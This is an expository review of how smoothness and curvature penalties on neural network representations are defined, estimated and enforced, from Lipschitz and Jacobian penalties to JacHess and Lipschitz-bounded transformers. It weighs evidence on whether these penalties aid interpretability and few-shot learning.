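# Smoothness and curvature penalties on learned representations: do they make networks easier to interpret and quicker to learn from few examples?

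## What is a smooth representation, and what is claimed for it?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer applies a function with adjustable weights to a list of numbers from the layer below and outputs a new list. The list at a given layer is called the representation, or embedding, of the input. The part of the network that produces it is the encoder, and the space in which representations lie is the latent space. In an image classifier, the encoder may turn 150,000 pixel values into 512 numbers, from which a small readout computes a score for each class. In an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, a decoder replaces the readout. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, write the encoder as h = f(x) and the full autoencoder as g(f(x)) ≈ x, where g is the decoder.

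A good representation makes later tasks easier to learn. The usual procedure is to train an encoder on a large general dataset, freeze it, and fit only a new readout for the task at hand (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024, *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*). Few-shot learning is the extreme case, where the new task comes with a handful of labelled examples, often one or five per class. For language models, "few-shot learning" usually means putting the examples in the prompt without changing any weights. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, for instance, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 2 eight solved question-and-answer pairs and then a ninth question.

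Interpretability is a looser term that covers at least three aims, and a network could allow any one of them without the others. One is to explain a single decision, such as which pixels led a classifier to answer "dog". Another is to read a latent dimension by varying one number in the representation and seeing what it controls, such as the tilt of a head. A third is to find a concept in the activations, usually as a direction in latent space along which inputs that contain the concept separate from inputs that don't.

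A smooth representation changes gradually as the input changes, and it bends little. Some researchers hold that this smoothness makes networks easier to interpret and helps them learn from few examples. If they are right, training should penalize curvature.

### Where the claim comes from

Ronald Katende, a mathematician at Kabale University in Uganda, put both halves into one sentence in November 2025. Katende (2025), in *Variational Geometric Information Bottleneck*, proposes to choose an encoder φ that maximises

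I(φ(X); Y) − β C(φ).

Here I is the mutual information between the representation and the label Y, a measure of how well one predicts the other. C is a penalty on geometric complexity, and β sets its weight. The penalty has two parts: the average squared size of the encoder's second derivatives, and a term for the number of dimensions that the representations occupy. In a remark on the first part, Katende writes that "smoother embeddings tend to be easier to interpret and to generalize from few samples". Katende later presents theorems and experiments, but supports this sentence by citing two landmark papers, from 2006 and 2000, neither of which shows this.

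The paper of 2006 is about labels. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, start from the common situation in which labelled examples are scarce and unlabelled ones plentiful. They assume that the data lie on or near a manifold, a surface of few dimensions inside the much larger space of possible inputs. They also assume that two points close together along this surface tend to have the same label. Their method then looks for a prediction function f that minimises three costs together:

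(error on the labelled examples) + γ_A ‖f‖²_K + γ_I ∫ ‖∇_M f‖² dP.

The middle term keeps f simple across the whole input space. The last term is new. In it, ∇_M f is the gradient of f along the surface, so the integral is large when predictions change quickly between neighbouring data points. Because the exact surface is unknown, the method joins each data point to its neighbours in a graph and adds up the squared differences in prediction between linked points, counting labelled and unlabelled points equally.

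Adding the manifold term improves classification. On a toy dataset of 200 points in two interlocking crescents, the method needs only one label per crescent to find a boundary that follows their shape. On handwritten digits, with 50 labelled images and 1,957 unlabelled ones, the error of a support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) fell from 23.6 to 12.7 percent when Belkin and colleagues added the term. On spoken letters, the improvement was three or four percentage points.

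It is less clear how much of this is due to smoothness. With γ_I set to zero, the method ignores the unlabelled data, so the comparison is between a learner trained on 2,007 images and one trained on 50. In sorting university web pages with 12 labels, a rival method that used the unlabelled pages without any manifold term did about as well (5.2 percent error against 5.4), although it did worse than the plain classifier on the digits. Later theory supports this doubt. *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning* (Niyogi, 2013) identified a class of problems where the saving in labels comes from knowing the manifold. On these problems, no learner restricted to labelled data can learn effectively, but one that knows the manifold, or learns it from unlabelled examples, needs relatively few labels.

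The 2006 paper also has no encoder. Its methods are kernel machines, which compare inputs through a similarity function that the user fixes in advance, and the penalty applies to the first derivatives of the final prediction. Second derivatives appear only in a list of alternatives, as "an intriguing generalization" that the three researchers did not try. They also did not test whether a person could interpret what the methods learned.

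*A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) introduced Isomap, a method for flattening curved data. The standard example is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet coiled up in three dimensions. Two points on adjacent turns of the coil can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours and estimates the distance along the sheet between any two points as the length of the shortest route through the links. It then places the points in a flat space so that the straight-line distances match those lengths as closely as possible.

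Tenenbaum and colleagues ran Isomap on 698 computer-generated pictures of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels and so a point in 4,096 dimensions. It reduced each picture to three coordinates: one tracked the left-right pose of the head (correlation 0.99), one the up-down pose (0.90) and one the direction of the light (0.92). On a thousand handwritten 2s, the first two coordinates tracked the bottom loop and the top arch.

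That is a good example of meaningful latent dimensions, and probably the reason for the citation. But the faces varied in exactly three ways because the programmers had built them that way. The evidence that the interpolated images look natural is the authors' own visual judgment. The paper uses no labels, so it has no few-shot test, and Isomap computes coordinates for a given set of points rather than training an encoder to which a penalty could be applied. Its guarantee covers only surfaces made by bending a convex flat region. For a sphere or a doughnut, it returns the best flat approximation. In one remark, the paper links curvature to sample size. Where the surface bends sharply, estimating distances along it may require an impractically large number of points. But those points are unlabelled, and the curvature is that of the raw data.

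Each half of the claim is also made separately. The half about learning is close to common sense in machine learning. *DReS* (2025), which presents a method for smoothing networks, starts from the premise that functions whose outputs vary in a controlled way with their inputs tend to generalise better. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) call smoothness the most basic prior assumption, but an insufficient one. A learner that relies on smoothness alone needs examples near every rise and fall of the function it is learning, and the number of rises and falls can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. They wanted smooth learners to work on top of a learned representation that had already removed most of this variation. Whether the representation itself should be smooth in the raw input is a separate question.

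*KANs need curvature* (Bagrow, 2026) gives the plainest recent statement of the claim that smoothness makes networks easier to interpret. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, places a separate learnable curve of one variable on each connection, and a person can plot and inspect these curves. Bagrow holds that to be interpretable they must be "readable, that is, smooth". Networks fitted to sin(x + y²) without a curvature penalty were accurate, but their curves were full of kinks. With a penalty on the squared second derivative, the curves resembled the true components x, y² and sin. On 14 formulas from physics, the penalised networks had the lowest total curvature every time. They were the most accurate on three formulas and within a factor of two of the best error on ten more. Here too, readability was judged by eye, with the help of knowing the right answer, and a plot of one curve is much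 easier to inspect than a representation of 512 numbers.

### Smoothness of the map

Rosca, Weber and colleagues call smoothness "a broad, vague, catch all term" in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020), and researchers do use it loosely. In pure mathematics, a function is smooth if it has enough continuous derivatives. That condition is of little use here because a function can satisfy it and still oscillate wildly. The useful measures quantify how fast a function changes, or how fast its slope changes.

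The oldest is the Lipschitz constant. A map f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Moving the input by some distance then moves the representation by at most K times as much. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), a thesis, defines smooth representations in language models this way. Constants multiply when functions are stacked, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper limit for the whole network, often a very loose one.

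The Jacobian carries the same information point by point. It is the table of all first derivatives, with one row for each number in the representation and one column for each number in the input. Its largest singular value at x is the greatest stretch that the map applies to a small step from x, and wherever the Jacobian exists this stretch is at most K. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, which counts every direction and not only the worst. The average of the squared Frobenius norm over the data is what Munn and colleagues call geometric complexity:

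GC(f) = E ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖²_F.

Geometric complexity is an average over the data and is closely related to the Dirichlet energy. A Jacobian penalty adds this average, or something near it, to the training loss. The average and the Lipschitz constant can differ greatly. For example, a function that is almost flat wherever there are data but changes very steeply in an empty region has low geometric complexity and a huge Lipschitz constant.

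A second-derivative penalty uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slope changes. Katende defines the curvature cost as E ‖∇²φ(x)‖²_F, the same kind of average as in a first-derivative penalty but with second derivatives instead.

Penalising slope and penalising change of slope can favour opposite functions. For example, the function 10x has slope 10 everywhere and a second derivative of zero. The function sin(10x)/10 is a shallow ripple whose slope, cos(10x), never exceeds 1 in size, but whose second derivative, −10 sin(10x), reaches 10. Averaged over whole waves, a squared slope penalty is 100 for the line and 0.5 for the ripple, while a squared second-derivative penalty is 0 for the line and 50 for the ripple.

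Which of the two matters depends on the use. A small second derivative means that a straight-line approximation made at one input remains good further away. The error after a step of size δ is at most δ²/2 times the largest second derivative. For the ripple and a step of 0.1, that bound is 0.05, half the height of the wave, so a local explanation soon becomes inaccurate. For 10x, the approximation is exact at any distance. A small first derivative limits the effect of noise in the input. Noise of 0.1 changes 10x by 1, but changes the ripple by at most 0.1.

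Calling a second derivative "curvature" is slightly inaccurate. Bagrow notes that the squared second derivative matches the squared geometric curvature of a graph only where the slope is small, because the squared curvature equals the squared second derivative divided by (1 + slope²)³. For example, the parabola x² has second derivative 2 everywhere, but its graph has curvature 2 at the bottom and about 0.002 at x = 5, where it is so steep that it looks straight.

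Stacking complicates matters too. For two functions in sequence the chain rule gives

f″(x) = φ₂″(φ₁(x)) · φ₁′(x)² + φ₂′(φ₁(x)) · φ₁″(x),

and the squared slope in the first term is the troublesome part. Take φ₁ = 10x and φ₂ = sin. Neither has a second derivative above 1, but sin(10x) has one that reaches 100. A network can therefore consist entirely of gently bending layers and bend violently as a whole. To keep its overall curvature low, something has to hold down the slopes as well.

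### Flatness of the set

Everything so far describes the encoder as a function. Manifold curvature instead describes the shape formed by the representations it produces. If these points lie near a surface in latent space, manifold curvature measures how far that surface departs from a flat plane.

Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, estimate curvature by passing 1,024 slightly altered copies of an image through the network, which gives a small patch of the surface at each layer. They fit a flat tangent plane to the patch, then a quadratic function that describes how the patch curves away from the plane. The eigenvalues of that function's Hessian are the principal curvatures, and the mean of their absolute values is the summary figure. They checked their code on spheres. An ordinary sphere of radius r has two principal curvatures of 1/r at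 each point, with product 1/r².

Keeping an encoder's second derivatives small can conflict with making its representations lie on a flat set. Suppose that the data lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 1. An encoder that copies its input, (x, y) → (x, y), has zero second derivatives, but its representations still lie on a half-circle with curvature 1. If the encoder instead outputs the angle of the point, a single number, the representations fill a straight interval, which is flat, but the squares of the encoder's second derivatives sum to 2 on the circle.

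Isomap treats faces the way the second encoder treats the half-circle, whereas a penalty on the encoder's second derivatives favours the first encoder. Katende cites Isomap in support of a Hessian penalty, but the two concern different objects and, on curved data, can lead to opposite choices of encoder.

### Straightness of a path

Some data come in order, such as the frames of a video or the words of a sentence. Their representations then trace a path through latent space, and the measure of interest is how sharply the path turns. Hosseini and colleagues, who take the formula from earlier work on vision and language, define the step from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next at a given layer as v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the path curvature as the angle between successive steps:

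c_k = arccos( v_{k+1} · v_k / (‖v_{k+1}‖ ‖v_k‖) ).

A turning angle of zero means the path is straight. The path (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) has steps (1,0) and (0,1), whose dot product is zero, so it turns by 90 degrees. All three points lie in a flat plane, so a path can bend even within a flat set. On the half-circle, the path through the points at 30, 90 and 150 degrees turns by 60 degrees under the encoder that copies its input and doesn't turn under the encoder that outputs the angle.

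The angle between steps differs from the angle between the representations themselves, a distinction that *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) draws for video. Shifting the three points to (100,0), (101,0) and (101,1) makes them almost parallel as vectors from the origin, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the path still turns by 90 degrees. So a representation can change slowly without following a straight path. A path can also turn only slightly at each step and still not be straight overall. For example, a path around a circle in 360 equal steps turns by one degree at a time and ends where it began.

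Straightening is a decrease in this angle. Hosseini and colleagues average the angles over a sequence and subtract the average at a later layer from the average at the first layer, so a positive number means straighter. The video work compares with the raw pixels instead and subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative number means straighter. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the same angle over a window of three to give a value for each word instead of for a whole passage. Hosseini and colleagues also report a variant, Menger curvature, which rescales each step to length 1 and takes the inverse radius of the circle through three successive points. A right-angled turn has a Menger curvature of about 1.41.

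A single word has a representation at every layer, and these form a path that is easy to confuse with the path through a sentence. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measures both. For a word's path through the layers, it computes one minus the cosine of the turning angle, and it also compares the path's total length with the direct distance between its ends. If a word's representations at three layers were (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the turn would score 1, and the path would be 1.41 times as long as the direct line. A sentence's path may be straight at each layer while its words' paths through the layers bend, or the reverse.

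### Flatness of the loss

Another large literature, on flat minima, concerns a different space, that of the network's weights. The loss is the network's error on its training data as a function of those weights. Munn and colleagues give two measures of its shape: the squared length of its gradient during training, and its sharpness at the end of training, which is the average second derivative of the loss over all the weights. Both measures describe how the loss changes when the weights vary and the inputs stay fixed.

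A network with two weights shows how sharpness can differ while smoothness in the input stays the same. Suppose the network computes a·b·x and is trained with squared error to output 10 when the input is 1. The weights a = 10, b = 1 fit this exactly, and so do a = b = √10. Both networks compute 10x, so they are equally smooth in the input, but the sharpness is 101 for the first and 20 for the second. The two kinds of flatness are connected, since Munn and colleagues cite a theorem that, for ordinary dense layers, training that favours shallow loss gradients also pushes geometric complexity down. However, this connection does not make a result about flat minima evidence about smooth representations.

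### Two ways to satisfy a penalty without changing anything

Take any trained network, divide its representation by 10 and multiply the weights of a linear readout by 10. Every prediction stays exactly as it was. The measures of smoothness do not:

| Quantity | After dividing the representation by 10 |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the encoder | a tenth |
| Squared Jacobian penalty (geometric complexity) | a hundredth |
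| Squared second-derivative penalty | a hundredth |
| Principal curvatures of the set | ten times larger |
| Angle between steps of a path | unchanged |
| Predictions | unchanged |

A Jacobian penalty may therefore fall a hundredfold only because the representations have shrunk. That need not help few-shot learning, because a rule that assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average representation gives the same answers at any scale. Shrinking the representations also increases the curvature of the set they form, because a small sphere bends more tightly than a large one.

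This problem is old. Alain and Bengio remark that the Jacobian penalty's success in autoencoders depends strongly on tied weights, which means that the decoder reuses the encoder's weights and so cannot grow while the encoder shrinks. Another remedy is to measure slope relative to something that shrinks along with it. In one of their bounds, Munn and colleagues divide geometric complexity by the squared distance between the averages of different classes.

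Shrinking a representation completely gives a constant function, which Rosca and colleagues describe as "very smooth, but not very useful". They suggest bounding the variation from below as well as from above, with K₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K₂‖x₁ − x₂‖, which is called bi-Lipschitz continuity. The lower bound stops the encoder from merging inputs that ought to remain distinct, but it doesn't remove the freedom of scale unless K₁ is fixed in advance.

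Second derivatives can also be misleading. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is two straight pieces joined at a kink. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is also made of flat pieces, perhaps billions of them. The second derivative is exactly zero inside each piece and does not exist at the kinks, where all the bending occurs. With enough short straight segments, such a network can imitate the ripple sin(10x)/10 as closely as anyone likes. But data points almost never fall on a kink, so a computer that evaluates the second derivative at the data points will report zero for the imitation, while the second derivative of the original reaches 10.

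For such a network, a literal second-derivative penalty is always zero and has no effect on training. The Jacobian penalty still works because the linear pieces can have nonzero slopes. Fitting a patch of neighbouring points also works if the patch is wide enough to span several kinks. Penalising the Hessian itself requires a curved activation function. Katende defines the curvature penalty through the Hessian, but the experiments on synthetic data use an encoder made of ReLU layers and penalise the squared Jacobian instead, which would penalise 10x two hundred times as much as the ripple.

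## How is smoothness enforced during training?

Researchers smooth a network by adding a penalty to its loss, by building a limit into its layers, or by choosing training settings that happen to have the same effect. A penalty is the most flexible of the three because it can act on any layer and on first or second derivatives, but the extra computation it requires is a drawback.

### Estimating a Jacobian penalty

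Drucker and Le Cun added a penalty on input derivatives to the training loss as early as 1992. In 2011, Rifai and colleagues applied the idea to representations in the contractive autoencoder, which adds the encoder's squared Jacobian norm to the reconstruction error. This penalty makes the encoder less sensitive to changes in its input. To reconstruct the input, the encoder must stay sensitive to the directions in which the data vary, but it can become insensitive to all others.

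Their encoder had a single layer, h = s(Wx + b), where s is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The derivative of output j with respect to input i is then h_j(1 − h_j)W_ji, so the whole penalty is

‖J‖²_F = Σ_j [h_j(1 − h_j)]² Σ_i W_ji²,

which costs little more than computing h itself.

Deep encoders have no such shortcut. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives, starts from one output number and works back to all the inputs, so each pass yields one row of the Jacobian. An encoder that turns 150,000 pixel values into 512 numbers needs 512 backward passes per image, and the full Jacobian has about 77 million entries. Training would repeat this computation for every image at every step.

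But the penalty needs only the sum of the squared entries, and a method that Hutchinson published in 1989 estimates that sum without the matrix. Draw a vector v with one random number per output, each independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Entry j of the product vᵀJ is Σ_i v_i J_ij, and its square is

Σ_i Σ_k v_i v_k J_ij J_kj.

On average v_i v_k equals 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise, so only the terms J_ij² survive. Adding up over j gives

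E ‖vᵀJ‖² = Σ_j Σ_i J_ij² = ‖J‖²_F.

The product vᵀJ also takes little compute. It is the gradient of the single number v·f(x) with respect to the input, so one backward pass computes it, however many outputs the encoder has. Training on the penalty takes a further pass to differentiate the squared length of that gradient with respect to the weights.

A single estimate can be far off. If the Jacobian has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true value is 9 + 1 = 10, and the estimate is 9v₁² + v₂². This gives 3.25 for v = (0.5, −1) and 21.25 for v = (1.5, 1). With normally distributed v, the standard deviation of one estimate is about 12.8, which is larger than the true value. Averaging n draws divides the error by √n. The error is also smaller when many directions contribute equally. With 512 equal singular values, it is about 6 percent for a single draw. A few draws per step are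 usually enough, since training averages over thousands of steps.

### Second derivatives

The Hessian is much larger because each output has its own table of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every input. The table for just one of the 512 outputs has 22.5 billion entries. The same method works in two stages. The first stage computes the gradient of one output z_j with respect to the input. The second takes the dot product of that gradient with a random vector v, which now has one entry per input, and differentiates the result with respect to the input. This yields vᵀH_j, whose expected squared length is ‖H_j‖²_F by the same argument as before.

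Each such estimate covers one output and takes an extra backward pass, so the compute required grows with the number of outputs. This is manageable for a classifier with two or ten class scores, but a representation of several thousand numbers requires some form of sampling. Other researchers have adapted penalties of this kind to classifiers with low curvature, generative models and the turning angle of a path.

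### JacHess, a penalty for language models

Derivative penalties can't be applied directly to text as they can to images, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, and no tiny change turns "cat" into "dog". Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, instead differentiate with respect to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. These numbers can vary continuously, so the derivative can be computed.

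Their method, JacHess, penalises first and second derivatives together at every layer:

Σ_k ( λ_k ‖J⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F + λ_k Σ_{d ∈ D_k} ‖H_d⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F ).

Here J⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Jacobian of layer k's representation with respect to the token embeddings, and H_d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Hessian of component d of that representation. D_k is a small random subset of components, redrawn for each batch. A layer means a whole transformer block, and the method sums the norms over all tokens in a sequence.

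The weights λ_k differ between layers. Before fine-tuning, Jukić and Šnajder estimate the Jacobian norm of each layer in the pre-trained model, collect these in a list j, and set

λ = ξ · softmax(−j),

where ξ is an overall strength. The softmax function turns a list into positive shares that add up to one, so the layers that are already smoothest receive the strongest penalty. If three layers had norms of 1, 2 and 3, their shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With norms of 10, 20 and 30 the first layer would receive practically everything, so the rule is sensitive to the units as well as to the order.

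The softmax rule penalizes the smoothest layers most, to preserve the pattern of smoothness that pre-training produced. When Jukić and Šnajder reversed the rule in the 2025 journal version, so that the roughest layers received the strongest penalty, all five models they tested did worse than with no penalty. Llama 2's average score was 81.9 with the reversed rule, 86.8 with plain fine-tuning, 88.3 with equal weights and 89.5 with the softmax rule. Whether smoothing helps therefore depends heavily on which layers it is applied to.

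Because the penalty needs no labels, JacHess alternates between ordinary training on labelled examples and training on the penalty alone, using a separate set of unlabelled text (1,000 passages by default).

Jukić and Šnajder tested BERT, OPT and Llama 2, pre-trained language models released between 2018 and 2023, on GLUE, a set of English tasks such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task and averaged the results over eight tasks and five runs. For comparison, the last column of the table shows another way to use unlabelled text, in which the model first continues its ordinary word-prediction training on that text.

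| Model | No penalty | JacHess on the training text | JacHess with unlabelled text | Continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 69.4 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 82.6 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.4 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.8 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 87.5 |

The full method gains between 2.0 and 4.5 points. Extra text alone doesn't explain this, since continued pre-training gained less on every model. Rescaling the representations doesn't explain it either, since that would leave the predictions unchanged. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because Jukić and Šnajder compared design choices on the same development sets they used for the main scores, which gave the best settings an advantage. Most of the other settings they tried on Llama 2 still beat plain fine-tuning.

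One of those comparisons is between penalising slope alone and penalising curvature as well. With only the slope penalty, Llama 2 scored 87.3, half a point higher than with no penalty. Adding Hessian terms for ten sampled dimensions per layer raised the score to 89.5. The middle-sized OPT model scored 82.6 with no penalty, 82.1 with the slope penalty alone, and 84.6 with the Hessian terms added. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the second derivatives, which is the best evidence so far that penalising curvature itself, as Katende proposes, has an effect that penalising slope doesn't. It isn't conclusive, because every sampled dimension adds another term to the sum, which makes the whole penalty stronger as well as broader. That may also be why 50 dimensions did worse than ten on every model. On BERT they did worse than none, which Jukić and Šnajder attribute to excessive smoothing.

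JacHess also improved calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. On the six tasks with two possible answers, it fell from 0.256 to 0.204 for the smallest OPT model, from 0.184 to 0.157 for the middle one and from 0.189 to 0.094 for the largest. For Llama 2 it fell from 0.167 to 0.089. A second measure groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. For Llama 2 this error fell from 0.034 to 0.017. All these figures are for raw outputs. Dividing a model's output scores by a constant after training is a common and much simpler remedy for overconfidence, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain it would have achieved.

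Smoothness in the embeddings may not carry over to real changes of wording, so Jukić and Šnajder also tested the models with some tokens replaced by a marker for unknown words. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, Llama 2 scored 78.6 without the penalty and 82.9 with it. The penalty's advantage grew from 2.7 points to 4.3. It also grew for BERT and the smallest OPT model, and stayed the same for the largest OPT model.

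Smoothing makes training 3.2 times as long when it is applied to as many unlabelled texts as there are labelled ones, and about 1.22 times as long when it is applied to a tenth as many.

### What happens with few labels

None of this is few-shot learning, since even the smallest of the eight tasks has about 2,500 labelled examples. Jukić's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, has experiments with fewer labels, but they use smoothness as an indicator and don't impose it. These experiments use active learning, in which the model helps choose which examples people label next. Each run started with 100 labels and added 50 at a time, up to 1,000 or 2,000.

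Jukić measured smoothness with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, rather than a Jacobian norm. The forest was fitted to the representations at each layer, and a layer counted as smoother the faster the forest's error fell as it took in finer detail. After five passes through the data, smoothness rose steadily towards the deepest layers, and the models generalised poorly. After fifteen passes, smoothness peaked in earlier layers and performance was much better. After a hundred, when the models had overfitted, smoothness was about the same in every layer. Jukić attributes the very smooth deep layers of the undertrained models to reliance on superficial shortcuts. If that is right, a smooth representation can be a sign that a model has learned too little.

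Jukić turned this pattern into a rule that stops training once the peak no longer moves towards the early layers. The rule saves scarce labels because it doesn't need a validation set. On a task of sorting questions into six types, with examples picked at random, BERT's average score over the labelling rounds was 0.706 with short training, 0.867 with longer training, and 0.873 with longer training and the stopping rule. Nearly all of the improvement came from training for longer. The rule more clearly improved consistency, reducing the variation between runs on the same task by more than half.

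### Limits built into the layers

Spectral normalisation sets a hard limit on how steep a network's slopes can be, whereas a penalty only discourages steep slopes. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of W, which is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation divides W by this value, so the layer can't increase any distance. If every layer is normalised and the activation functions don't increase distances either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

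Power iteration finds the largest singular value of W without a full decomposition. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ. The direction that W stretches most soon dominates. If the singular values are 4 and 2, each round multiplies the vector's component along the first direction by 16 and its component along the second by 4, so after five rounds the first has grown 1,024 times as much as the second.

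Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value also shrinks the others. Singular values of 4, 2 and 0.5 become 1, 0.5 and 0.125, which may make the weaker directions hard to detect. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F instead pushes all singular values towards 1. A square matrix with zero penalty preserves all distances, so it neither stretches nor erases differences. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods, along with others that construct every weight matrix to satisfy the limit or restrict the optimiser to matrices that satisfy it.

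A hard limit provides a guarantee that a penalty evaluated at sampled points can't. If a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L, and the highest score exceeds the second highest by M, then no change to the input smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the decision. With L = 1 and M = 1, that distance is about 0.71. The guarantee also avoids the rescaling problem, because dividing all the scores by ten divides both M and L by ten.

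Transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, don't fit this scheme. Their attention layers compare tokens by multiplying functions of the input with each other, and such products have no maximum slope, just as x² has none. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's representation to a standard spread, is also a problem because it enormously magnifies differences when the original spread is close to zero. Comparing tokens by squared distance instead gives attention a finite maximum slope, but the bound still depends on sequence length, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

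Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalisation, shrank the attention scores and limited the size of the weights after every training step. A standard residual connection adds a layer's result to its input. Even if the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this sum can double the difference between two inputs, and twelve such layers could multiply it by 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the input and result, which keeps the constant at 1 as long as the activations stay small.

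This worked well on a small scale. A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60 percent accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published model (1.29 against 1.47), although that model may not have been carefully tuned. But on internet text, with 145 million parameters, a model with a constant of at most 10 predicted only 21.2 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an unrestricted model. To match the unrestricted model, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the limits until the guaranteed bound on the constant was 10²⁶⁴, and train on four times as much text.

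The bound is as large as 10²⁶⁴ because it multiplies the worst case of every layer. Those worst cases never occur together, so the bound doesn't mean that the network was wildly unstable. The restricted network trained stably without the usual safeguards, and its largest activation in a sample of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. But a bound this large guarantees nothing useful. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those for convolutional networks, the older design for images.

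### Smoothing as a side effect

Many routine training choices also make networks smoother. Rosca and colleagues list early stopping, dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay and data augmentation. The connection is easy to see for noise. If ε is a small random change to the input with variance σ² in each direction, then

E ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² ‖J‖²_F,

so training a network to give the same representation for an input and a noisy copy amounts to a Jacobian penalty, without computing any derivatives.

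Optimiser settings affect smoothness less directly. In 2022 Benoit Dherin and colleagues reported that higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight decay each lower geometric complexity. The first layer partly explains why. If it computes a = Wx + b, and δ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a, then the derivative with respect to the bias b is δ and the derivative with respect to the input x is Wᵀδ. High learning rates and small batches tend to steer training towards regions where derivatives with respect to the weights and biases are small, which keeps δ small. Weight decay keeps W small. Together, these effects keep the derivative with respect to the input small, even without an explicit penalty on it.

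The learning rate can affect a network's smoothness even without a penalty, which complicates experiments. Rosca and colleagues trained two classifiers of handwritten digits, without any penalty, at different learning rates. The two differed in smoothness throughout training, even at the same test accuracy. So a difference in smoothness need not matter for accuracy, at least on an easy task. A penalty of a given strength can also have quite different effects at two learning rates, and comparing networks with and without a penalty is informative only if all other settings have been chosen with equal care for both.

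### How smoothing goes wrong

A network can also lower a Jacobian penalty by merging inputs that should stay separate, which does more damage than shrinking its representation. Suppose an encoder learns to tell dogs from cats under a strong penalty. The task doesn't require it to separate terriers from spaniels, and mapping both to the same point lowers the penalty. Its accuracy on dogs and cats is unaffected, but no later readout can recover the breed, however many examples it gets. This is the most serious risk for few-shot learning, because new classes often depend on distinctions that the original training could ignore.

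One defence is to penalise slopes that are too small as well. Rosca and colleagues give the general form of a gradient penalty as

λ E ( ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖² − K² )².

If the target slope K is zero, the penalty always favours a flatter function. If K is above zero, the penalty is lowest when the slope equals K, so it also discourages functions that are too flat. This is a weak safeguard against flatness for a function with many outputs, because the total slope can equal K even when the slope in some directions is zero.

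A penalty also acts only at the points where it is evaluated, usually the training examples. Rosca and colleagues compared a gradient penalty with spectral normalisation on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. The gradient penalty made the network smooth around the data but allowed it to be steep elsewhere. Spectral normalisation made the network smooth everywhere, and it then fitted the data poorly.

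A global limit can be too strict. If two classes are 0.2 apart and the score has to rise from −1 to 1 between them, the slope must reach 10, but a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change its score by only 0.2 over that gap. This is enough in principle, since a score of 0.1 has the same sign as a score of 1. Accuracy still suffered in practice, partly because spectral normalisation restricts every layer separately and so rules out many functions whose overall slope would have been acceptable. Raising the constant to 10 largely fixed this, as did enlarging the scale of the data. The right limit therefore depends on the units of the input, and no value is safe for all tasks. Rosca and colleagues cite evidence of the same trade-off in larger classifiers, where lowering the Lipschitz constant makes them harder to fool but sharply reduces accuracy beyond a certain point.

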